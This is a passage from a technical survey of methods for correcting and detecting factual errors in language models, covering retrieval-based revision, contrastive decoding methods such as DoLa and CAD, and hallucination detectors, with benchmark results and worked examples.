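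These scores measure whether the retrieved evidence supports a text, not whether the text is true. One passage correctly stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC, but RARR found a page from MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed NBC to MeTV. RARR also does not carry its edits through an argument. It corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but left in place the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand. When Gao and colleagues had PaLM extract short answers from the revised texts, accuracy rose by roughly 5% on Natural Questions but fell slightly on StrategyQA, where the texts were chains of reasoning.

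Mask-to-Correct+, from Santra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-to-Correct+*, dispenses with the trigger. It corrects single claims, and does not first ask whether a claim is false. The system lists the names and phrases in the claim and picks up to ten to mask, choosing each phrase v by

α · sim(claim, v) − (1 − α) · max sim(v, s)

Here sim measures similarity of meaning, and the maximum runs over the phrases s already chosen. The first term favours phrases central to the claim, and the second penalises near-duplicates. After choosing "Marta Ilves", for example, the method would select "1931" over "Ilves".

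The system makes a separate copy of the claim for each masked phrase. A language model fills each gap using three passages retrieved with the whole claim as the query. The system then picks the version with the best score, based on how well the evidence supports it and how much it overlaps with the original wording. Mask-to-Correct uses one retriever, while the "+" version repeats the process with four retrievers and takes a majority vote.

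Santra and colleagues tested Mask-to-Correct on FEVER, a set of general claims checked against Wikipedia, and on 100 scientific claims from SciFact. Their main score, SARI, compares the words a system kept, added and deleted with those in a reference correction. Using Qwen-2.5-32B, a plain prompt with retrieved evidence scored 46.9 on FEVER, Mask-to-Correct with its best retriever scored 50.4, and the version that votes across four retrievers scored 50.7. On SciFact the scores were 36.3, 41.7 and 38.5, so voting helped very little on FEVER and hurt on SciFact. The choice of retriever made a larger difference, since BM25 alone scored 46.0 on FEVER, compared with 50.4 for the best retriever.

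When Santra and colleagues added a step that checked each claim first and corrected only those judged false, scores fell by 0.6 to 5.4 points across all four combinations of model and dataset. A false claim that the check wrongly passes is never corrected. This result counts against always checking for errors before editing, but the test used isolated claims, more than half of the FEVER test claims were false, and none of the tasks involved question answering.

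The scoring rule can also protect an error. For the false claim "*The Giver* is a TV show", one candidate correctly said "film". The evidence supported it slightly better, at 0.997 against 0.975, but its overlap with the original was 0.767, and the unchanged claim naturally scored 1. With equal weights, the totals are

film: (0.997 + 0.767) / 2 = 0.88
TV show: (0.975 + 1) / 2 = 0.99

and the system kept the TV show.

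Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways of repairing a claim using only the supplied documents. One text stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the possible prison term. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it gave "She could face 15 years in prison". Across all 916 texts, deletion kept 64% of the text and rewriting 80%, but deletion removed more of the content that automatic judges considered unsupported. Those judges often disagreed with one another and with the human annotations, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the size of the differences.

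The same experiment also tested how often the system alters clean texts, meaning those in which annotators had found no errors. The detector wrongly flagged 176 clean texts, and the repair step altered 83.5% of them. The detector correctly passed another 1,581, so the full system altered about 8% of all clean texts, close to RARR's 10%. This low rate is mostly due to the first, coarse check. The second check, on single claims, caught 86% of the unsupported ones, but annotators had not marked 60% of the claims it flagged.

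### Grading the documents

Corrective RAG (CRAG) applies a trigger to the retrieved documents before the model writes anything. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained a small model of 0.77 billion parameters to score how relevant each document is to the question, usually for ten documents. Two thresholds then decide what happens:

- If at least one document scores above the upper threshold, CRAG splits the documents into strips of a few sentences, discards the irrelevant strips and gives the rest to the answering model.
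- If all documents score below the lower threshold, CRAG discards them and searches the web with keywords taken from the question.
- In all other cases it uses both the filtered documents and the web results.

In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt CRAG with free components and a different answering model, Phi-3-mini. On 1,385 PopQA questions about obscure subjects, CRAG scored 54.4%, compared with 51.4% for plain RAG using the same model. The original paper reported 54.9% for CRAG.

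The version that scored 54.4% did not search further when the documents were poor. Adding a Wikipedia search improved accuracy on the ambiguous cases from 19.3% to 23.0%, but total accuracy fell to 53.2%. The gain over plain RAG therefore came from filtering rather than from fetching better evidence. Part of it may also have come from using more documents, because the plain system used only the top one. The gain was measured in a single run.

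Yalavarthi examined nine of the scoring model's decisions and found that it mainly checked whether the names in the question appeared in the document. In the opera example, a page about *The Glass Harbour* might score well because it contains the right name, even if it doesn't give the composer's date of death. Something similar seems to have happened with questions about people's religion, where the scoring model usually approved at least one document but the system answered only 5% correctly.

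### Model calls and delay

Naive RAG needs one search and one answer. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) reports that an external search takes 100 to 500 milliseconds, so a single search adds at most half a second, plus the time to read the passages. Targeted retrieval repeatedly pauses the model to search. In the paper's tests with Llama-3.1-8B, an answer took 2.3 seconds without retrieval, 6.4 seconds with DRAGIN and 6.8 seconds with FLARE. A system that searched even more often, 86 times per 1,000 tokens, took 9.2 seconds.

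Zhang and Pei reduced the delay by predicting, several tokens ahead, that the model would need evidence, and starting the search while the model was still writing. Their method took 5.2 seconds and scored half a point lower in exact match on HotpotQA than the 9.2-second system.

In other methods, model calls take more computation than searches. SeaKR samples 20 continuations to decide whether to search and, if it searches, another 20 for each of three passages. These can run in parallel, so they add more computation than waiting time. For a passage that raises six questions, RARR needs three calls to generate the questions, six searches, six comparisons and up to six edits. Mask-to-Correct took 10.2 hours to process the FEVER claims with one retriever and 37.5 hours with the vote. CRAG needs much less computation because its scoring model is small and the large model answers only once.

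Limited access to a model also restricts which methods a developer can use. DRAGIN needs attention weights and SeaKR needs internal states, and companies that sell access to closed models do not normally provide either. FLARE needs token probabilities. RARR and CRAG work with text alone, so a developer can use them with any model.

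## The case for changing how the model chooses its words

Retrieval gives the model more text, but many errors happen when the model already has the answer. The strongest models in Calderon and colleagues' test had encoded nearly all the facts but often failed to recall them. Sok and colleagues could correct many errors by supplying only the first token of the right answer. Even when the prompt includes a document with the correct date, a model may still write an outdated one from its training.

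In such cases the right token often ranks just below the top one. In the opera example, the model gave 1931 a probability of 0.40 and 1937 a probability of 0.35, so a small adjustment would fix the sentence. Decoding-time correction tries to make that adjustment without a search or a document collection, and usually without training. It acts on every token, so it needs no separate step to find the doubtful ones.

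The main difficulty is deciding which tokens to make more likely. Most methods compare the model's prediction with a deliberately worse one, and favour the tokens whose probability rises most from the worse prediction to the model's own. Contrastive decoding, which dates from 2022, took the worse prediction from a smaller model. Its successors take it from the same model, for instance by using an intermediate layer or withholding the source document.

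### DoLa: late layers against early layers

A language model is a stack of layers; LLaMA-7B has 32. Each layer passes a vector to the next, and an output step turns the last vector into token probabilities. Applying that output step to an earlier layer's vector shows what the model would predict if it stopped there.

In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tracked LLaMA-7B's next-word prediction at each layer as it answered a question about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize. The prediction settled in the middle layers for function words and words copied from the question, but kept changing until the last few layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986". They inferred that the late layers add factual knowledge. In their illustration, a model asked for the capital of Washington State gives "Seattle" a high probability at every layer, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia",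 rises in the later layers. A method that favours words whose probability rises across layers would pick "Olympia".

DoLa scores each token x by the change in its log-probability between an early layer M and the final layer N:

F(x) = log q_N(x) − log q_M(x), if q_N(x) ≥ α · max q_N

F(x) = −∞ otherwise

A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and scales them to add up to 1, then turns them into probabilities. DoLa chooses M afresh for each token. From a set of candidate layers it takes the one whose distribution differs most from the final one by Jensen-Shannon divergence:

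JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/A) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/A), where A = (P + Q)/2

This is 0 for identical distributions and log 2 for distributions with no token in common.

Suppose that in the opera example the chosen early layer gives 1931 a probability of 0.30 and 1937 a probability of 0.05. Then

1931: log(0.40 / 0.30) = 0.29

1937: log(0.35 / 0.05) = 1.95

and the model writes the correct year.

The condition with α is a plausibility cut-off. Without it, a nonsense token whose probability rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 would have a score of log 100 = 4.6 and outscore both years. With α = 0.1, the value Chuang and colleagues used, a token needs a final probability of at least 0.04 here. The cut-off also preserves the model's confident choices, because if the final layer gives one token a probability of 0.95, no other token can reach the required 0.095.

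Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four sizes of LLaMA, mainly using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. The table gives percentages with ordinary decoding and then with DoLa. MC1 is the share of multiple-choice questions on which the best answer scores highest. MC2 is the share of the total probability that goes to correct answers. The third column is a combined score for the truth and informativeness of free-form answers.

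| Model | MC1 | MC2 | True and informative | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 60.1 → 64.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 66.6 → 67.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 69.9 → 72.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 70.5 → 72.9 |

The MC2 gains are very large, but MC1 hardly changed for the three bigger models. If DoLa had shifted that much probability to correct answers, more of those answers should have ranked first. The free-form gains also call for caution. With DoLa, the 33B model's truthfulness fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, but its combined score rose because it declined to answer 8% of the questions instead of 38%.

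### The re-test of DoLa

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried DoLa on ten models from several families and found a mistake in the original scoring. Researchers normally score a multiple-choice answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, which are never positive, so extra tokens cannot raise the total. Chuang and colleagues had added up the raw values of F, without the softmax, and these were all positive. A ten-token answer averaging 0.5 per token would beat a four-token answer averaging 1.0, by 5 to 4. On many TruthfulQA questions the right answer is the longest one. Da Silva and colleagues could raise the scores without contrasting any layers, by adding a constant to every token's score.

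The table gives MC2 with correct scoring, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 |

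Llama 1 7B still improved, but to 0.52 rather than the reported 0.64. Of the other models, only Pythia, an older one, gained more than 0.01.

The exact figures depend on the settings, which Da Silva and colleagues chose to maximise MC1. Llama 1's 0.52 came from a run with no plausibility cut-off, and the model scored 0.44 with the original α of 0.1. For Qwen 2 72B, α = 0.1 gave between 0.51 and 0.60 depending on the candidate layers, which is still a loss, but a smaller one than in the table. On FACTOR, where a model must pick the true continuation of a news text, Llama 1 7B improved from 58% to 63%, and no other model gained more than a point.

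Da Silva and colleagues also examined the idea behind DoLa by tracking the probabilities of right and wrong answer tokens from layer to layer. In the models they plotted, both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, so an early layer gives no reason to prefer one over the other. If it assigns both years a probability of 0.001, DoLa's scores are log 400 = 5.99 for 1931 and log 350 = 5.86 for 1937, and 1931, the wrong year, stays ahead. The cause of this pattern is unclear. In OLMo, whose developers published checkpoints from training, it was present after the first 100 billion tokens of text.

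Other groups' results mostly agree. *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports an MC2 of 55.7% for the chat version of Llama 3 8B, both with and without DoLa. But *LayerCake* (2025), which proposes a newer layer-contrast method, reports 64.6% for Llama 3 8B with DoLa. This is close to the inflated scores in the original DoLa paper and may reflect the same length bias. If so, DoLa is an unreliable baseline for newer methods.

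*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention to choose which early layer to contrast. This does not obviously help if the probabilities of right and wrong tokens rise together, because then every earlier layer is uninformative. *PruneCD* (2025) departs further from DoLa by contrasting the model with a copy of itself that has some layers removed. That copy still runs through to the final layer, so its predictions may be more informative than those of an early layer. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes others that extrapolate beyond the last layer or contrast strong and weak "experts" in models that use only some of their parts for each token.

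### Context-aware decoding

When the prompt contains a document, there is a more direct contrast. Context-aware decoding (CAD), from Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, runs the model twice at every step, once with the document and once without it. It combines the two sets of logits, the raw token scores that a softmax turns into probabilities:

score(y) = (1 + a) · logit(y with document) − a · logit(y without document)

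Setting a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Raising a favours tokens that the document made more likely. If the document doesn't change the model's token probabilities, CAD has no effect on them.

In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, LLaMA was given a text listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022 but still gave the number of wins as "Two", which had been true when its training data was collected.

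In the opera example, suppose the prompt contains a biography that correctly gives 1937, while the model remembers 1931. With a = 0.5:

| Token | Logit with document | Logit without document | CAD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 (correct) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 · 2.0 − 0.5 · 0.5 = 2.75 |
| 1931 (remembered) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 · 2.2 − 0.5 · 2.4 = 2.10 |

Ordinary decoding would choose 1931, which scores 2.2 against 2.0 for 1937, but CAD chooses 1937. If these were the only two candidates, CAD would raise the probability of 1937 from 45% to 66%.

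The rule has no information about which source is right. Suppose instead that the model's learned answer, 1937, is correct and the document misprints it as 1931. The same numbers apply with the years exchanged. Ordinary decoding would keep the correct 1937, but CAD replaces it with the misprint.

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on Natural Questions with a supporting document, and on NQ-Swap, which replaces the answer in each document with another name or date. NQ-Swap counts the altered answer as correct, so it rewards faithfulness to the document, not truth. With a = 1, LLaMA-30B improved from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap and from 23.8% to 34.0% on the unaltered documents. FLAN-T5, which had been trained to follow instructions and to answer Natural Questions, gained less. Its 11-billion-parameter version improved from 73.0% to 77.1% on NQ-Swap but dropped from 85.5% to 82.5% on the unaltered documents.

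That drop now looks typical of instruction-following models. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, ran CAD on six such models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The average score rose by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted what the models had learned, but fell by 2.1 points on ordinary, true passages, where Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 6.2. On the ordinary passages, CAD turned 7.1% of the models' correct answers into wrong ones.

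CAD can break an answer even when the model and the passage agree. If the model already knows the answer, the passage hardly raises its logit, so CAD hardly rewards it, while other words from the passage may gain a lot. Suppose the right token has logits of 3.0 with the passage and 2.9 without, and another name in the passage has 2.6 and 0.5. With a = 0.5 the scores are

right token: 1.5 · 3.0 − 0.5 · 2.9 = 3.05

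other name: 1.5 · 2.6 − 0.5 · 0.5 = 3.65

In one of Lee and colleagues' cases, the question was who plays Zooey in a film, and the passage read "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly without CAD but answered "Zooey Rice" with it.

### Repairs to CAD

Lee and colleagues traced part of the problem to the prompt used for the contrast. Leaving out the passage also means rewording the instruction to use it, so CAD changes two things at once. Their method makes the two changes separately:

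s = ℓ + γ_D (ℓ − ℓ_D) + γ_E (ℓ − ℓ_E)

Here ℓ is a token's log-probability under the full prompt, ℓ_D is its log-probability when the prompt tells the model to ignore the passage, and ℓ_E is its log-probability when the prompt contains an unrelated passage. Changing the passage typically affected the predictions about 22 times as much as changing the instruction. But the instruction mattered mainly when the passage and the model's memory disagreed, so emphasising it does little harm when they agree. Lee and colleagues therefore gave the instruction twice the weight of the passage, with γ_D = 1 and γ_E = 0.5.

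The method gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, and it made 3.7% of previously correct answers wrong, about half as many as CAD. A plain instruction to follow the passage even when it contradicts the model's own knowledge added 3.4 points on NQ-Swap without changing the decoding, and the decoding method added another 6.5. A method that follows passages more closely also follows false ones more closely, so Lee and colleagues advise checking passages from uncontrolled sources first.

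Another option is to contrast only when necessary. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, put a gate in front of CAD:

1. If the predictions with and without the document are similar, and the model is confident without it, the system uses the prediction without the document.
2. Otherwise, if the model has a clear favourite with the document, the system uses that prediction.
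3. In the remaining cases it uses a contrast like CAD's.

In one example, a model had learned that the United States normalised relations with China on 1 January 1979, but the passage it was given mentioned a major announcement in 1978. CAD and ordinary decoding with the passage both gave 1978, while the gated method kept the correct date.

The third case covered only 1% to 2% of tokens. When Tao and Agrawal removed the contrast, scores changed by at most one point on four sets of 100 questions. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing between the model's memory and the document rather than blending them.

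The gate did far better than CAD on questions that the model could answer correctly and confidently without a document, but it was less effective where the model was less sure. On 100 questions with misleading passages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 50% without the passages, 29% with them and 31% with the gate.

### DeCoRe: switching off the heads that copy

Gema and colleagues created the worse prediction by damaging the model. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some of them, known as retrieval heads, specialise in copying details from the prompt. To find them, DeCoRe hides a fact in a long text, asks for it, and measures how often each head copies the right tokens. It then sets the output of the top-scoring heads to zero. The damaged copy tends to make up details instead of copying them, and DeCoRe contrasts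 it with the intact model:

log p(x) = (1 + α) · log p_intact(x) − α · log p_damaged(x) + constant

In the main version, α equals the entropy of the intact model's prediction. If the model gives one next word nearly all the probability, α is close to zero and DeCoRe changes almost nothing. For the candidate years in the DRAGIN example, α would be about 1.25.

The table gives results for the chat version of Llama 3 8B, in per cent. The first two columns are for questions with a document and the last two for questions without one. The DeCoRe row is for a simpler version of the method with a fixed α.

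| Method | Natural Questions | NQ-Swap | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 69.7 | 60.6 | 56.6 | 26.6 |
| DoLa | 69.7 | 60.8 | 56.6 | 26.6 |
| CAD | 69.8 | 74.2 | – | – |
| DeCoRe | 70.6 | 64.4 | 56.9 | 26.9 |

Using entropy raised DeCoRe's NQ-Swap score to 66.1%, still 8 points behind CAD. The order on NQ-Swap was the same with the larger Llama 3 70B, and greedy decoding scored 76.1%, DeCoRe 79.8% and CAD 84.7%. On unaltered documents, DeCoRe scored slightly higher than CAD with both models.

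On TriviaQA and PopQA, where the model had no document, DeCoRe gained less than half a point. A small gain is to be expected, because DeCoRe contrasts the model's predictions with and without its ability to copy from the prompt. So neither DoLa nor DeCoRe noticeably improved this model's recall from memory, and the argument against retrieval is strongest for errors of recall.

### Retrieved examples in the scores

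Retrieval-augmented decoding (RAD) retrieves information without putting documents in the prompt. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, start from a small set of questions with verified answers. They slide an eight-token window along each answer and, at each position, store an embedding of the window and the model's logits for the next token. Ten answers produce about 300 pairs.

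During generation, RAD embeds the last eight tokens of the new text and finds the stored windows whose similarity s exceeds a threshold, usually 0.7. It averages their logits, weighted by similarity, and adds the result to the model's own:

final logits = model's logits + α · Σ (s_i / Σ s_j) · stored logits_i

If no window is similar enough, nothing changes. In one case the model had written "The" and was about to continue with "Yeti", but the stored logits shifted it towards the correct "coelacanth".

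Nguyen and colleagues compared RAD with other methods on four open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. A judge model rated each answer for truth and informativeness, and the main score is the product of the two rates. The figures are percentages averaged over the four models.

| Method | TruthfulQA | WikiQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 51.9 | 67.5 | 53.6 |
| CAD | 50.6 | 64.4 | 52.9 |
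| DoLa | 52.4 | 67.4 | 54.4 |
| RAD | 54.8 | 68.8 | 55.2 |

RAD had the best average on all three sets, but the margins were small. Its lead over greedy decoding on TruthfulQA was about 12 of the 417 test questions. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, DoLa beat it with Mistral-7B and CAD beat it with Gemma-2-9B. CAD was probably at a disadvantage throughout, because it is meant for prompts that include a document to rely on.

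Unlike DoLa, RAD uses outside information, the verified answers, so it matters how closely those answers match the test. With Qwen2.5-7B, RAD beat greedy decoding on TruthfulQA by 2.3 points. When Nguyen and colleagues removed stored windows identical to the current one, the lead shrank to 0.9 points. RAD usually still helped when the stored answers came from a different dataset, but Qwen2.5-3B scored 48.4% on WikiQA with RAD, compared with 50.4% with greedy decoding.

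RAD rarely changes tokens when the model is confident. With Qwen2.5-7B, it changed almost none of the tokens in the more certain half of the decoding steps and 37% of those in the least certain quarter. In the opera example, it could change the year, but the result would depend on what it retrieved. An answer about someone else who died on 12 May would have a very similar eight-token window, and its logits would favour that person's year of death.

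### Joint decoding of internal and retrieved answers

The methods so far adjust a single answer. GuarantRAG, from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, has the model write two, then merges them. The first comes from memory and provides the structure. The second comes from the retrieved documents and provides the facts. An auxiliary model cuts the second answer into segments with one fact each. As the base model writes the final text, the system finds the segment s* closest in meaning to the current sentence and adds its vector to the model's hidden state h before the output step:

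h′ = h + γ · h(s*)

In the opera example, the answer from memory would contain "died on 12 May 1931" and the answer from the documents would contain "Ilves died in 1937". When the model came to her death in the final text, the segment from the documents would be the closest match and should push it towards the right year.

GuarantRAG requires training a copy of the model to write the second answer. It uses direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. In each pair, the preferred text is the retrieved one and the rejected text is the model's own answer from memory, even when that answer was right. Zhao and colleagues accept this because the trained copy never writes the final text.

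Their tests on HotpotQA with Qwen3-14B measured the effects of merging and the special training separately. Standard RAG scored 34.5% exact match. Merging without the training scored 37.1%, training without merging 38.2%, and both together 40.7%. Merging, which changes only the decoding, therefore added 2.6 points by itself. An answer took 4.2 seconds instead of 3.2.

### Cost and access

The methods differ in how much computation and memory they need. DoLa adds only a small delay, since the early layers run anyway. RAD needs one pass through the model and about 5 milliseconds of lookup per token, but 100 stored TruthfulQA answers take up 12 gigabytes. CAD runs two prompts side by side. Lee and colleagues' method runs three and takes 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling.

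Access to the model's internals is the stricter limit. CAD and its variants need the model's scores for the candidate tokens at every step, and RAD needs all the logits. DoLa, DeCoRe and GuarantRAG also read or change the model's internal states. As with DRAGIN and SeaKR, this mostly restricts developers to open models. Tao and Agrawal tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 with and without documents, but could not run the contrastive methods on them because OpenAI does not expose the token logits. Zhao and colleagues offer a substitute for closed models, in which prompts replace the change to the hidden state and a small local model picks among several candidate fragments. They report that it is slower and less accurate.

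## Can a system tell which of its statements are wrong?

Naive RAG retrieves documents for every question, so it does not require a prediction of where the model will go wrong. Targeted retrieval and selective correction do require one, because an error that their trigger misses stays in the answer. Adaptive retrieval, which determines for each question whether to search, has the same weakness. False alarms are also a risk, since a corrector may make correct statements wrong.

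### Fixing and breaking

Suppose a model writes 1,000 statements and 200 of them are wrong. A detector flags 70% of the wrong statements and 20% of the right ones. A corrector then fixes half of the wrong statements it receives and breaks a tenth of the right ones:

fixed: 200 · 0.7 · 0.5 = 70

broken: 800 · 0.2 · 0.1 = 16

net gain: 70 − 16 = 54 statements, or 5.4 percentage points

With a perfect detector, the same corrector would fix 100 statements and break none. Without a detector, it would receive all 1,000 statements, fix 100 and break 80, for a net gain of 20 correct statements.

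The result depends heavily on how many statements were wrong to begin with. If only 20 of the 1,000 are wrong and the other rates stay the same, the system fixes 7 statements and breaks about 20. Fixes and new errors balance at about 54 wrong statements. A detector and corrector that help a weak model can therefore make a strong one less accurate, unless the rate of false alarms or broken answers also falls.

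### Token entropy

The error signal that takes the least compute is the model's uncertainty at each token, which FLARE and DRAGIN use. It works well on short answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, measured an AUROC of 94% for token entropy with Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, but only 74% on long factual answers.

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports 47% to 51% for Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of texts, which is no better than guessing. This may differ from the result of Obeso and colleagues because they scored only names, dates and similar items, whereas entropy at ordinary words mostly reflects the choice of wording.

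### Disagreement among sampled answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with wording by comparing meanings. The model answers the same question ten times. The system puts two answers in the same cluster C if each implies the other, and computes the entropy over clusters:

SE = −Σ p(C) · log p(C)

In the simplest version, p(C) is the cluster's share of the samples. Ten differently worded answers that all give 1937 form one cluster, so the semantic entropy is 0, although the entropy over exact wordings would be log 10 = 2.30. If four answers give 1931, four give 1937 and two give 1933, the semantic entropy is 1.05.

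Semantic entropy was a clear advance in 2024, with an average AUROC of 79% across 30 combinations of tasks and models, compared with 69% for entropy over wordings. However, the clustering by meaning can still go wrong. When asked when BSkyB's digital service launched, LLaMA 2 sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The system treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

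Long texts need extra steps, because two versions of a biography may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. This gives each claim its own score, which targeted retrieval needs, but it takes many model calls.

Semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats. If all ten samples give the same wrong year, 1931, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if they all gave the right year. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and it applies to any method that compares a model's outputs with one another, including methods that compare whole chains of reasoning.

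### Probes on internal states

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at a token and estimates the chance that the token belongs to an error. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the internal state, the training sets w and b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. It needs no extra samples and adds almost no delay, so it could trigger a search while the model is still writing.

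Training a probe requires labelled errors, so Obeso and colleagues had five open models write long factual answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark each name, date or citation as supported or not. They also trained a stronger probe with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the model. The table gives AUROC in per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. The training data included no medical prompts from HealthBench or mathematics problems from MATH.

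| Detector | Long factual answers | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 71.2 | 64.7 | 84.2 | 68.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 71.4 | 60.4 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
| Linear probe | 86.7 | 87.3 | 94.8 | 86.4 |
| LoRA probe | 90.5 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 87.5 |

With the threshold set to flag 10% of the correct items in the long factual answers, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the wrong ones and token entropy caught 30%. If 200 of 1,000 statements were wrong, the corrector from the calculation above would produce a net gain of 64 correct statements with the probe and 22 with token entropy.

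The automatic labels are noisy. In a test with planted errors, Claude missed 19% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The probes also mainly detect wrong names and dates, and a sentence that states a false relation between two real people may contain neither. An AUROC of 90% is also not enough for every use. When Obeso and colleagues had models withhold answers that the probe marked as doubtful, achieving a meaningful cut in errors also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

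Probes do not always transfer to new material as well as these did. Obeso and colleagues found that, on long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 10 points lower than probes trained on long answers. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison also did worse on datasets it had not seen in training.

Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, trained a classifier on Llama-3-8B's attention to retrieved passages. Its AUROC reached 77% on the group of datasets it was trained on. A version that also used attention to the question and the instructions reached 82%, but it may partly have learned which subjects, such as finance, tend to produce wrong answers. On other groups of datasets, scores dropped by up to 16%.

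### Errors that a model repeats confidently

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied confident errors about facts that models have learned. As in the 2024 study by Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, they caused the errors by altering the prompt, for example by presenting the question as a child's request for help with a school project. Whether they measured certainty by token probability or semantic entropy, 10% to 40% of the resulting errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

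Training Mistral-7B to follow instructions led it to assign higher probabilities to its errors. About a fifth of the base version's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-following version's errors were above 0.9. Simhi and colleagues used prompts that tend to cause errors, so the shares in ordinary use may differ.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, also included facts that a model may not hold. They put each question to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B in up to 30 wordings, with several instructions and decoding settings. They classed an error as recoverable if any version produced the right answer, and as persistent if none did and the model never expressed doubt. (Their name for persistent errors is "confabulations", which Farquhar and colleagues use for nearly the opposite, errors that vary from sample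 to sample.)

When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were persistent. Allowing the models to answer "I don't know" reduced this to 4%, because they then expressed doubt about most of these errors under at least one prompt. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 50% of the errors that remained persistent and 36% of the recoverable ones, though results varied widely between detectors.

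The kind of error also affects how often a correction succeeds. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged but only 2% to 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors. This is a problem for targeted retrieval, because some of the errors for which a document is most necessary are also the hardest for its trigger to detect.

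Internal states were the best uncertainty signal for finding persistent errors, but *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that they mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. A model that had learned to associate "capital of Washington State" with Seattle would produce that wrong answer by much the same internal process as a right one.

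### CORTEX: reading the answer with and without the documents

When an answer comes from retrieved documents, a detector can check whether they influenced each token. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, have a separate open model read the finished answer twice, once with the documents and once without, and subtract its internal states at each token i:

Δh_i = h_i (with documents) − h_i (without documents)

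A year that matches the biography in the prompt should produce a clear change, and an unsupported year a weaker one. But a token can also rest on the documents indirectly, through an earlier sentence of the answer. CORTEX therefore computes a second feature, which subtracts the changes at earlier tokens j, weighted by the attention α that token i gives them:

c_i = Δh_i − Σ α_ij · Δh_j

A small trained classifier turns both features into a score from 0 to 1. Because unsupported tokens usually come in runs, a last step smooths the scores on the assumption that neighbouring tokens share a label 99.3% of the time. In a three-token text with scores of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.95, the middle score would rise to 0.99.

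Furumai and colleagues trained and tested CORTEX on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, using three reader models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 92% to 94%, but its average precision was only 55% to 59%. Average precision is the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported, averaged over thresholds. It is much lower than AUROC here because unsupported tokens are rare. If 50 of 1,000 tokens are unsupported, a detector that catches 80% of them and flags 10% of the supported ones will flag 40 tokens correctly and 95 wrongly.

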